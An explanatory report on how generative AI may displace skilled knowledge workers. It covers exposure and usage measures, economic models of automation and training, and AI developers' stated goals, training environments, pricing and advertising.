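# AI and the displacement of skilled knowledge workers: what developers, investors, employers and platforms say, and what the labour market shows

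## Displacement, exposure and the ways a job can be lost

Generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images on request, now does work that employers used to pay only trained people to do, such as drafting contracts, translating manuals and writing programs. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people have disagreed about whether generative AI is taking that work away from lawyers, translators, programmers and accountants. AI developers, their investors and the employers who buy AI all make claims about this. Economists look for the effect in payroll, survey and tax records, and their findings often don't match those claims.

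Some of the mismatch comes from vocabulary. A knowledge worker is someone paid mainly to produce or judge information, usually after long training. Tax advisers and software engineers are knowledge workers, but surgeons, though just as highly trained, mostly are not, because the core of their job is manual. Displacement is a fall in demand for people to do a job because AI does some of the work. It includes dismissals, but also cases where a firm stops recruiting, pays less or gives a freelancer fewer commissions.

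### Why desk work comes first

A decade ago, according to the research institute Brookings, the public debate assumed that automation most threatened "routine" jobs in factories and offices. Industrial robots replace repeated movements, but a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce more of it, can take on work whose materials and product both fit on a screen. Unlike plumbing, a great deal of professional work meets that condition.

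The usual measure is AI exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, or for which people already use it. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) found that exposure to language models tends to rise with an occupation's pay and is lower in occupations where routine manual work or industrial robots matter most. No workers in the occupations that need the least preparation had jobs with more than half their tasks exposed, compared with 34.5% of workers in occupations that typically require a bachelor's degree and about 26% in those that require the longest training. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a measure based partly on actual use and found a similar pattern, with the most exposed quarter of US workers earning 47% more on average than workers with no exposure.

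Records of what people do with AI also show the dip at the very top. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) found in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* that use of Claude peaked in the upper quarter of the wage scale, among programmers and web developers, and was low for the tasks of anaesthesiologists, who earn more but work with their hands.

Seniority may matter as much as profession. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) suggest that AI substitutes most easily for codified knowledge, which people write down and teach formally, and makes tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and find hard to write down, more useful. If so, a newly qualified lawyer is at greater risk than a partner in the same firm. Estimates from Anthropic's (2026) survey of Claude users fit this idea. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their tasks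 that AI can do about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did.

### Five ways for work to disappear

An employer can dismiss staff, leave posts empty when people resign or retire, or hire fewer newcomers. In the last two cases, no current employee loses a job, but someone who would have been hired isn't. An employer can also keep its staff and pay them less. A client can stop commissioning a freelancer, who is not legally an employee.

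The official American definition of displacement is narrower than this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), in *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, counts wage and salary workers who lost or left a job because their plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work for them, or their position or shift was abolished. *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*, from the trade publication Distribution Strategy, reported the Bureau's total for 2023 to 2025 as 7.4 million people, up from 6.3 million in the previous survey. Among those who had held the job for at least three years, 44% lost it because their position or shift was abolished. The Bureau's categories do not distinguish positions abolished because of AI from those abolished because of a merger or a budget cut. The count also excludes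 freelancers and people who were never hired.

Other federal sources fill some of the gaps. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* (2026) both went through them one by one. Set against the five channels, the coverage looks like this:

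| Channel | Where it can appear in US data | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Displaced-worker survey, claims for unemployment benefit, advance notices of mass layoffs | The reason; the many unemployed people who never claim; small employers, which need not give notice |
| Post left unfilled | Monthly counts of hires and separations | The occupation, since these counts are by industry; no one need become unemployed |
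| Slower hiring | The same monthly counts; new job starts in the household survey | Would-be entrants, who often have no previous occupation on record and may stop looking |
| Lower pay | Earnings surveys and employers' wage records | Hours, in most sources, so that a pay cut and a shorter week look alike |
| Lost freelance contracts | Tax forms, after a year or more | Most of the loss, since employer surveys and benefit claims largely leave out the self-employed |

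A separation, in these counts, is any end of a job with an employer, whether by layoff, resignation or retirement.

The employment surveys are either quick or detailed, but not both. The monthly payroll survey gives employment by industry, so it counts a bank's programmers and tellers together. The annual survey of employment by occupation separates them, but each of its estimates pools three years of employers' answers. The monthly household survey also records occupations, but Beech points out that it is hard to narrow down to a group such as computer programmers. New kinds of work are slow to get their own categories, and data scientists had none until 2018. Response rates are also falling, and in August 2026 the Labor Department was seeking data from technology companies to supplement its own, according to Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026).

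None of the main employment series gives the cause of a change. The Census Bureau now asks businesses whether AI is raising or lowering their headcount, but employers' answers can miss jobs lost because of what other firms do. The Congressional Research Service recounts that from 2004 to 2011, employers in a federal survey of mass layoffs attributed an average of 11,000 job losses a year to moving work abroad. Later studies of trade flows associated imports from China with the loss of about 76,000 manufacturing jobs a year over the same period. A firm that shrinks because a rival imports more cheaply can truthfully say that it moved no work abroad. Similarly, a translation agency could lose clients to AI without using AI itself.

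### Rating what AI could do

Because displacement is so hard to observe, much research instead examines which jobs AI is able to affect. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks, or distinct pieces of work. O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists the tasks in each occupation. The version that Eloundou and colleagues used had 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks, ranging from monitoring a computer system for faults to setting up a hospital ventilator.

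Their team, three of whose four members worked at OpenAI, put one question to each task: would a language model cut the time a person needs for it by at least half, without loss of quality? Quality counts as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. There are three grades:

- **E0**: the model saves little or no time, or makes the result worse.
- **E1**: the model alone, in an ordinary chat window, at least halves the time.
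- **E2**: the model alone does not, but software built on top of it could.

A job's score, beta, is then

beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2,

where E1 and E2 stand for the shares of the job's tasks with each grade. The half weight allows for the investment that the extra software requires.

A job with ten tasks, of which four are E1, four are E2 and two are E0, has a beta of 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Counting only the E1 tasks gives a lower bound of 0.4, and counting the E2 tasks in full gives an upper bound of 0.8. The published occupation scores also give double weight to tasks that O*NET marks as core to the job. If the two E0 tasks were core and the other eight were supplementary, beta would drop from 0.6 to 0.5. With or without that weighting, beta is a weighted share of the tasks that would go at least twice as fast with AI, half of them only after someone has built the necessary tools, and not the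 fraction of the job that AI can do.

On this scale, the average occupation scored 0.30 when people graded it and 0.34 when GPT-4 did. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with more than half exposed. But the grades are rough. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed only about two-thirds of the time. The raters knew language models well but did not come from the range of occupations they graded, and barbers scored surprisingly high. The grades are also based on the language models of early 2023, before AI agents could work through a long assignment alone.

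### Measuring what people use AI for

Anthropic has tried to measure use directly in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. For the first, Handa and colleagues used an automated classifier to match each of a million Claude conversations from December 2024 and January 2025 to the O*NET task it most resembled. They also sorted the conversations by how the person and the model divided the work. Automation use, in which AI does the task in place of the person, made up 43% of conversations. In these, the user either handed over the whole task or kept pasting error messages back until the result worked. The other 57% were complementary use, in which the person still does the task with AI's help (Anthropic calls this "augmentation"). These users refined a draft together with the model, learned about a subject or had their own work checked.

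That split depends on fine distinctions. In the 2025 scheme, asking Claude to add concrete metrics to a draft marketing strategy was an example of complementary use. In Anthropic's June 2026 report, asking for an edited email and then for a more casual version is an example of automation use. The proportions also change. Automation use had overtaken complementary use by the autumn of 2025, but according to Anthropic's January 2026 report, complementary use was ahead again that November, by 52% to 45%.

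In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory combined the two approaches in a measure they call observed exposure. A task adds to a job's score only if the Eloundou ratings mark it as feasible and Claude's records contain enough work-related use of it. Automation use gets full weight and complementary use gets half. The job's score is the average over all its tasks, weighted by the time each takes. If the ten tasks of the job above take equal time, and the records show automation use for two and complementary use for one, observed exposure is (2 + 0.5) / 10 = 0.25, compared with a beta of 0.6.

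Real occupations have gaps this large or larger. In computer and mathematical jobs as a group, the feasible share was 94% and the observed share was 33%, although the observed share for computer programmers alone was 75%. The weights of 1 and 0.5 are based on a judgement that automation use threatens jobs more, and nobody has estimated them from job losses.

Conversation records also usually don't show what the user does for a living, so classifiers tend to file chats under generic tasks. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) brought out this weakness in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by surveying workers instead. They showed each respondent the ten most important tasks of their occupation and asked which ones they did and which of those AI helped with. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as editing written materials, a task that O*NET lists for the occupations of only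 2.4% of workers. That category includes both a lawyer polishing a brief and a scientist polishing a paper. The Eloundou ratings and similar scores also did not predict use especially well, accounting for between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers in particular used AI less than their exposure would suggest.

The same survey gives the best available figure for how much people use AI at work. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, employed US adults aged 18 to 64 spent 4.1% of their work hours using generative AI in late 2024 and 6.3% in mid-2026. The share who had used it for work in the previous week rose from 28.2% to 39.2% over the same period. By workers' own estimates, it was saving 2.2% of all work hours by mid-2026, or a little over 50 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

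### Why a high score is not a forecast

People often cite exposure scores in public debate as counts of jobs at risk. Eloundou and colleagues designed theirs without distinguishing AI that helps a worker from AI that replaces one. If a task takes half the time, an employer may need fewer people, or the service may become cheap enough that customers buy much more of it.

Legal limits, incompatible software and the need for a person to check the result can also slow or prevent feasible uses of AI. Authorising drug refills at a pharmacy is rated as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of anyone using Claude for it. A lawyer whose research goes faster still has to appear in court. The task lists may also leave out tacit skills that a job depends on. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if tasks are a poor description of how most work gets done, their analysis largely fails.

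Observed exposure avoids some of these objections because it is based on use. It also correlates slightly with the government's employment projections, which are 0.6 percentage points lower for every ten points of exposure, while beta alone shows no such correlation. Comparison with the projections is a weak test because, as Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge, they have added little to a simple extension of past trends. Massenkoff and McCrory also cite a well-known attempt to measure which American jobs could move abroad. It classed about a quarter of them as vulnerable, but ten years later most of those jobs had maintained healthy employment growth.

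## What economic models predict for expert work

Predicting job losses from task exposure requires a theory of how employers and customers respond once AI can do a task. Most economists start from the task model, in which employers assign each task to people or machines, whichever does it more cheaply. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, use this model to separate three effects.

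In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, automation always reduces workers' share of the income from production because it moves tasks from people to machines. They call this the displacement effect. But automation also makes production cheaper, so people buy more, which increases demand for the tasks that people still do. This is the productivity effect. New tasks that people do better than machines create a reinstatement effect, which always raises both workers' share and the demand for labour.

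Workers' total pay equals the value of output multiplied by their share of it, so AI that reduces their share lowers total pay unless output grows enough to compensate. If the share falls from 60% to 54%, output has to grow by about 11% to keep total pay the same. AI that is only slightly cheaper than the staff it replaces brings little growth, so workers as a group lose. Economists call this "so-so" automation. Replacing a paralegal with a mediocre system that is barely cheaper could therefore reduce total pay more than replacing the same paralegal with an excellent one.

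New tasks can offset displacement, but they have not always come fast enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute slower US employment growth over the three decades before their study to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, along with weaker creation of new tasks and slower productivity growth. New work tends to favour experts. According to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, which summarises research by David Autor and colleagues, it pays a premium because it requires expertise that is still scarce. Public policy can help create new work. Factory construction during the Second World War, for example, seems to have moved local workers into better-paid, more skilled jobs. The task model can't predict whether AI will learn the next set of new tasks as quickly as people do.

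### When cheaper work means more jobs

For a single profession, the size of the productivity effect depends largely on its customers. Demand elasticity is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25%, so that an accountant finishes 125 tax returns in the time that 100 used to take. If wages stay the same and are the firm's only cost, each return now costs 1/1.25 = 0.8 of what it did. If the firm passes the whole saving on, the price falls by 20% and the quantity sold grows by a factor of 1.25^elasticity. Dividing by the new output per worker gives the change in employment:

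employment factor = 1.25^elasticity / 1.25 = 1.25^(elasticity − 1).

The middle column below shows the results. The right-hand column shows them for a 10% price cut, which customers would see if the firm kept half the saving as profit or if wages made up only half its costs.

| Demand elasticity | Change in employment if the price falls 20% | Change in employment if the price falls 10% |
|---|---|---|
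| 0.5 | −11% | −16% |
| 1 | 0% | −11% |
| 2 | +25% | −1% |

With the smaller price cut, the elasticity of demand has to exceed about 2.1 for the profession to grow. The price of the AI raises this threshold further.

Wages don't stay fixed either. A profession in growing demand has to pay more to attract trained people, so prices fall less and fewer jobs appear. In a shrinking profession, lower pay saves some jobs, so part of the displacement shows up as pay cuts. Elasticity also varies. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, in the newsletter aleximas, gives the example of ten workers who each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers want no more calculators than before, nine workers lose their jobs. Most households likewise need only one tax return a year, however cheap it gets, but it is harder to say when a company would have enough software.

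One firm's experience can also be a misleading guide to the whole industry. A law firm that cuts its fees may win clients from its rivals and hire more lawyers, but law firms can't all gain clients this way.

### When tasks depend on one another

The calculation above treats the 25% gain as fixed. In many jobs, the gain from automating one task depends on how well someone does the others, since a brilliant analysis is of little use to a client who doesn't understand it. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models this dependence. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer used the seal to illustrate production in which one bad step can ruin the whole product.

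In the version that aliases such as "O-ring jobs" usually refer to, a job has n tasks, and its output is the quality of all of them multiplied together. A worker has h hours, spreads them evenly and produces a quality of a per hour spent on a task. Output is then

(a × h / n)^n.

If the firm automates k of the tasks at a quality of θ, the worker can spread the same hours over the n − k that remain, and output becomes

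θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k).

A hypothetical financial adviser has ten hours to divide between analysis and client meetings. Each hour adds one unit of quality to a task, and output is the product of the two qualities, so five hours on each gives 5 × 5 = 25. If AI does the analysis at the same quality of 5, the adviser can spend all ten hours on meetings, and output doubles to 5 × 10 = 50. Even if the AI were only half as good at analysis as the adviser was, output would still be 2.5 × 10 = 25. Gans and Goldfarb call this shift of time to the remaining task the "focus" mechanism. Partial automation can therefore raise a worker's income, and exposure scores, which add up tasks, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other.

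The doubling depends on the strong assumption that twice the time on a task gives twice the quality. A two-hour client meeting is rarely twice as good as a one-hour meeting. Once extra time stops improving the work, the adviser can only use it to see more clients, and whether there are more clients also depends on elasticity.

The outcome reverses when AI can do the last human task. Suppose it could also run the meetings at a quality of 5. Output would fall from 50 to 25, but the firm would make the switch if the adviser's pay exceeded the value of the lost output (leaving aside the cost of the AI). So AI doesn't have to match a person at the final task to replace them. According to the aleximas article, a firm also has much more reason to spend, say, $10 million automating the only task left in a job than one of twenty, because only the first lets it stop paying someone. A reader commenting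 on the article concluded that, on this logic, office workers become more and more valuable and then abruptly lose that value.

By the same reasoning, aleximas considers long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, to be in more danger than management consultants, who have seven or eight. That comparison assumes the consultant's tasks stay together in one job, but an employer might give the data work of five consultants to AI and all their client meetings to two people. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, by Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), models a firm that shapes jobs by choosing how to divide steps between people and AI. In the model, AI tends to take over runs of neighbouring steps. They also report evidence consistent with this: a step is more likely to go to AI if AI already does the one next to it, and AI is used less in jobs whose exposed steps are scattered among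 steps done by people. Two jobs with the same exposure score can therefore have quite different prospects.

### Losing the easy tasks or the hard ones

For simplicity, the O-ring model treats all of a worker's tasks as equally difficult. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) instead ranks tasks by the expertise they require, and makes different predictions as a result. In its model, a worker can do any task up to their own level of expertise but none above it, and must do every task in the job that machines don't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

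If automation removes a job's easy tasks, workers spend more time on work that few others can do. Their pay rises, but employment in the job falls because fewer people qualify. If automation removes the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, so employment rises and pay falls. These changes in pay and employment are relative to the rest of the economy.

Two groups of clerks illustrate the difference between automating an occupation's easier tasks and automating its harder ones. From 1980 onwards, computers took over many routine tasks in both bookkeeping and stock control, so the two occupations would have scored about the same on a count of exposed tasks. But accounting clerks lost mostly their easier tasks and kept problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost some of their harder tasks and kept counting and stocking shelves. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeepers and accounting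 clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

Autor and Thompson then tested the idea on 303 occupations. They compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured expertise by the vocabulary of the descriptions instead of judging each task by hand. A rare word that mostly appears in one field, such as "conduit", suggests specialist work. In occupations whose remaining and new tasks required more expertise, pay rose and employment fell relative to other occupations. A rise in expertise of one standard deviation went with about 18% higher pay, and a rise a tenth of that size went with about 5% lower employment. The number of tasks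 mattered separately, and occupations that lost tasks shrank.

The number of accounting clerks may have fallen because the job became harder to enter, or because productive clerks had already met all the demand for bookkeeping. Autor and Thompson acknowledge the second explanation, but their model excludes it by assuming a demand elasticity above one. A few occupations also contradict the model, in which every occupation keeps some simple tasks that only people can do. Telephone operators, for example, largely vanished. The vocabulary measure also works badly for managers, because their official task descriptions contain vague phrases like "improve efficiency" and so get low scores for expertise.

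The inventory clerk's case is the more worrying one for professionals. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, apply the theory to AI and argue that automating expert tasks makes an occupation more productive but tends to lower its wages, because more people become qualified to enter it. A headcount would not show this kind of displacement, since the profession could grow while its established members earned less. Licensing partly protects lawyers and accountants, because newcomers would still need a licence even if AI had taken over the tasks that used to justify requiring one.

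### Juniors, seniors and the price of training

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models firms as hierarchies in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and pass unusual problems up to more knowledgeable "solvers". In the model, who benefits most from AI depends on whether it can work alone. If it can only advise, it mostly benefits the least knowledgeable, who get help with problems they couldn't otherwise solve. If it can also do the routine work itself, it mostly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can direct AI in place of junior staff. AI agents that finish long assignments alone are closer to the second kind. Experiments in which weaker workers gain most from an AI assistant are therefore consistent with a fall in demand for juniors, since different kinds of AI can cause the two.

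If AI replaces juniors, it is unclear where future seniors will come from. The economist Gary Becker pointed out that firms have little reason to pay for general training, because a rival can hire the trained worker away. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, Luis Garicano explains that juniors usually do useful work while they learn, so the firm recovers its costs before they can leave. A law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate's contract review. If AI does the review, the firm loses the income that paid for the training.

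Garicano and Luis Rayo put this bargain into a formal model. The apprentice can't afford to pay for training and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the employer provides it in exchange for menial work and stretches the training out. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that AI has opposing effects on the employer's profit from an apprentice, because it lowers the value of the menial work but can raise the value of a trained expert. *Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares these effects using one ratio, the value of what a graduate produces with AI divided by the value of what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above e, about 2.72, apprenticeships are sure to be at least as profitable as before AI. If AI alone produced work worth $100,000 a year, a graduate using AI would have to produce about $272,000 worth to reach that threshold.

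Below that threshold, the employer has less knowledge left to sell, training gets shorter, and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse. The exact number depends on the model's setup. A later version of *Training in the Age of AI* keeps the threshold at e but compares a fully trained graduate with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Firms would find either ratio hard to measure, so the threshold is more useful for explaining why some careers could survive and others not than for predicting what will happen to any one of them.

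Automation can weaken training even if firms hire as many juniors as before. In the model in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025), novices learn tacit knowledge by working beside an expert and become as skilled as that expert. They compete for the best experts by accepting lower pay, but pay can't fall below zero. They also can't borrow to pay for a better mentor, because a lender can neither verify tacit knowledge nor repossess it. Students can borrow for law school because a lender can verify a degree. Novices can therefore offer only their work in exchange for training, and automation reduces the value of that work.

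In Ide's model, when the best experts automate entry-level tasks, they need fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire go to weaker experts, learn less and later become weaker mentors themselves. Output rises at first, but growth can slow afterwards, and in some cases the long-run loss outweighs the gain. But if AI cuts the time that experts spend supervising each project, they may take on so many more projects that they train more novices in total. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, but notes that the theory depends on whom young workers end up learning from, and there is hardly any direct evidence on that. So far there are only anecdotes of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The baseline model assumes that juniors learn equally from every routine task. If AI removes only tasks that taught them nothing,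 the loss would presumably be smaller.

### The case for steering the technology

These models all take as given which tasks AI can do. Some economists argue that people choose which tasks it learns, and that markets tend to lead them to choose badly. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), Erik Brynjolfsson warns against concentrating on AI that imitates people. Replacing a worker task by task is the easiest kind of innovation because the firm can leave everything else as it is. But making the same things more cheaply has limited value. Clay pots and horse-drawn carts would not make a society rich even if they were free. Most of the value created since ancient times came from new goods and services, which also created new work, and 60% of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. The trap is that workers whom machines can easily replace also lose the bargaining power to claim a share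 of the gains.

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson make a broader historical argument that innovation has no fixed direction, and that the people with the power to choose it have often preferred machines that replace workers to machines that make them more useful. They warn against so-so automation, which firms adopt for small savings while workers bear most of the cost. Farboodi, Koh and Xia reach a related conclusion in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), using a model in which data both improves tasks that machines already do and lets them take on new ones. Without intervention, the economy in their model almost always collects the wrong mix of data, and a planner could do better by changing which tasks the data covers. Even so, full automation takes a very long time in the model, as people's share of tasks gradually shrinks.

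Two of the earlier models make it look harder to steer AI toward helping workers. In Autor and Thompson's model, automating the same task can raise pay in one occupation and lower it in another, so a developer can't tell from the task alone whether a product will help workers. In Ide and Talamàs's model, restricting AI to advising people, rather than letting it work by itself, would help the least knowledgeable but reduce total output. Brynjolfsson, however, expects larger gains from AI that works with people, mainly because of goods and services that do not exist yet, which are hard to model.

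*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) gives a different argument for intervention, one that does not depend on the direction of innovation. It shows how firms could replace more workers than is good for their own profits. Because workers are also customers, a firm that replaces one keeps all the savings in wages but loses only its own share of that worker's spending. Its rivals lose the rest.

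One of their numerical examples shows the size of the effect; the $100,000 wage used here is this report's addition. Seven equal firms sell to the same market, and AI can do a worker's tasks for $30,000, which saves $70,000. A replaced worker recovers 30% of the lost income elsewhere and spends half of any income in this market, so each replacement reduces the seven firms' combined sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100,000 = $35,000. The firm that replaces the worker loses a seventh of that, $5,000. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and the extra cost rises by $1,000 for every percentage point of the workforce already replaced. A firm acting alone stops when the extra cost reaches $70,000 − $5,000 = $65,000, at 65% of its staff. If the seven firms could decide together, they would count the full $35,000 loss and stop when the extra cost reached $70,000 − $35,000 = $35,000, at 35%.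 Owners and workers are both worse off at 65% than at 35%.

No firm gains by automating less, because it would still lose customers when other firms cut jobs. Agreements to limit automation fail for the same reason. A universal basic income supports demand, but neither it nor a tax on profits changes what a firm saves by replacing one more worker. In the model, the policy that works is a tax on each automated position equal to the loss that falls on rivals, here $30,000. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a tax authority would have to find out how much each firm had automated, and that a tax in one country could push automation abroad.

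The result depends on how quickly displaced workers recover. If they found new work at the same pay, the distortion would disappear, and if they found better-paid work, firms would automate too little. Falling wages would weaken the incentive to automate but would hurt the workers who kept their jobs. In the basic model, owners spend nothing in the market, and AI produces no more than the people it replaces. If owners spend their profits there, the gap between 65% and 35% narrows. More productive AI widens the gap but also gives customers more for their money.

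The model fits a whole economy better than a single profession. Lawyers spend very little of their income on legal work, so a law firm that replaces its associates barely reduces demand for legal services. The associates' lost spending would fall on restaurants, housebuilders and shops, and it would be substantial only if workers in many occupations were displaced. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that displacement has not yet reached the scale or speed needed to cause the problem, which they describe as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis. They suggest looking for profits that fall across an industry during mass layoffs, which would be hard to explain any other way because cheaper production normally raises profits.

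## Whether AI developers aim to replace workers

If people choose which tasks AI learns, as Brynjolfsson, Acemoglu and Johnson argue, then AI developers' aims matter. Critics often accuse developers of deliberately positioning AI to compete with workers. The accusation could be about a company's stated goal, what it trains its systems to do, or how it prices or advertises them, and it can be true in one of these senses but not another. For example, a developer might train a model to complete whole legal assignments alone but sell it as an assistant, at a monthly price per lawyer.

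### Stated goals

Among the largest developers, OpenAI has the most explicit goal. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

The definition describes an ability to do paid work, and nothing in the charter urges employers to replace anyone. But "highly autonomous" rules out software that needs a person to direct each step, and an employer who could rent such a system for less than a salary would have an obvious reason to do so. OpenAI promises in the charter to use its influence for everyone's good and to avoid concentrating power unduly, but it does not promise that people will keep their jobs. The company's emphasis has shifted since then. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes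 the principles that chief executive Sam Altman published in April 2026 as more conciliatory, more political and less focused on AGI.

Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2025 by three former members of the research group Epoch AI, explicitly aims to replace workers. According to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mechanize Aims for ‘Automation of All Work’*, co-founder Tamay Besiroglu announced that it would supply what AI developers need "to enable the full automation of all work". Two months later, Besiroglu said that the founders wanted a fully automated economy as fast as possible, according to Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025). Besiroglu defends this goal by arguing that automating all labour would create enough wealth to raise everyone's standard of living.

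Anthropic's position is less clear. Before selling shares to the public in November 2026, it had to file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Scherer (2026), in *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn’t Nigh*, quotes a passage from the statement that values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year, and takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks AI could do virtually all of that work. But the passage describes the near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive, and leaves open what comes later.

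In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading an AI system's ability by the share of skilled adults it outperforms, and separately grading how much autonomy people give it, from tool to independent agent. Under this scheme, a system could outperform most experts and still be a tool. Microsoft named its main AI product Copilot, which implies a human pilot. But its 2025 Work Trend Index, an annual report on office life, described three phases. In the first, each employee gets an assistant; in the second, agents join teams as "digital colleagues"; and in the third, people set the direction while agents run whole business processes. People are still in charge in the third phase, but a company might need far fewer of them.

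### Training in simulated offices

How an AI system is trained is better evidence of its purpose than its developer's mission statement. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Training a model for office work this way requires both a practice environment, such as a simulated desktop with files, email and ordinary software, and an automatic way to score the result. To practise bookkeeping, a model might get a folder of invoices and a ledger with three errors, and score a point only if it corrects all three.

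Mechanize builds such environments for other AI developers. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company aims to produce a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that could join a team online and plan, delegate and fix its own mistakes as a colleague would. The founders thought existing environments were too crude for this because they lacked internet access, realistic software and other agents to work with. The company began with software engineering, and TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that it was already working with Anthropic. Developers also pay professionals to write practice tasks and grade the answers.

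The ledger exercise scores the model on finishing the job alone, not on how much better an accountant works with its help, which would be slow and expensive to measure because every attempt would need an accountant. Training of this kind therefore favours AI that takes over whole tasks, even at companies whose executives talk about helping workers. Brynjolfsson warned of something similar in *The Turing Trap*, although the cause here is partly that solo work is easy to score. The training doesn't determine how people will use the model, since one that can correct a ledger alone can also check an accountant's corrections.

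### Charging for the work

Most office software is priced per user. Microsoft launched its Copilot for office workers at $30 per user per month, so it loses half its Copilot revenue from a customer that halves its staff. A seller that charges per completed piece of work has an incentive to replace staff, because it earns more when its software does more of their work.

Customer service was the first big market for this. In 2023, Intercom, which makes customer-service software, set a price of 99 cents for each query that its AI agent, Fin, resolves. Suppose a company has 40 support staff who answer 20,000 queries a month, and it pays $100 a month for each person's software, a total of $4,000. If an AI agent resolves half the queries and the company cuts its staff to 20, the software seller loses $2,000 a month in user fees. But if the seller also provides the AI agent at 99 cents per resolved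 query, it gains $9,900 a month.

There is also a more innocent reason to charge by outcome. Buyers distrust new AI products and don't want to pay for failures, so the seller takes on that risk. The size of the risk depends on how success is defined. Intercom counts a query as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, which some customers presumably do because they have given up. Salesforce, a larger business-software company, launched its Agentforce agents in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the conversation solved anything.

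Some sellers set a price per "digital worker", which encourages buyers to compare it with a salary. The Information reported in March 2025 that OpenAI had discussed charging up to $20,000 a month for agents capable of doctoral-level research. Developers also sell access to their models by the amount of text processed. The charge rises with the amount of work the AI does, but it is the same whether the AI replaces an analyst or helps one.

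### "Stop Hiring Humans"

The best-known advertisement for replacing workers came from Artisan, a small San Francisco start-up. Its AI agent, Ava, looks for potential customers and emails them, which is usually a junior salesperson's job. In 2024, Artisan put up billboards in the city that read "Stop Hiring Humans". It promised on another that its AI workers wouldn't complain about work-life balance. Jaspar Carmichael-Jack, the chief executive, later said that the company had wanted attention and didn't really want people to stop hiring humans, and Artisan itself continued to hire them.

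Other companies sell AI under a job title. Cognition introduced its programming agent, Devin, in March 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Such advertising shows that the seller hopes to draw on the buyer's wage budget, but it is weak evidence of what the product can do. At the time, Devin could reliably do far less than its title implied. A product sold as an "assistant" may also replace workers, if the firm that buys it uses it to avoid filling a vacancy.

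### Reasons for selling a tool

OpenAI now mostly presents its products as a way for people to do more. Its *AI for human agency* is about the "capability overhang", the gap between what AI can do and what most people use it for. The typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much of its computing power as the typical user, on a wider range of tasks, and OpenAI argues that this lets power users produce more valuable work. OpenAI sees the main danger as most people using AI too little, and expects people who learn to use it well to create new economic opportunities for themselves.

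Anthropic also has usage data that it considers a better fit with AI that helps workers than with AI that displaces them. Its June 2026 report compared work conversations about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations with those from the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn in the better-paid group, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns, so they were more involved in the work. Long-standing users also delegate less. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), people who had signed up at least six months earlier handed over a whole task in 29% of conversations, compared with 38% for newer users. They may have learned that collaborating with Claude gives better results, or people who work that way may be more likely to keep using it.

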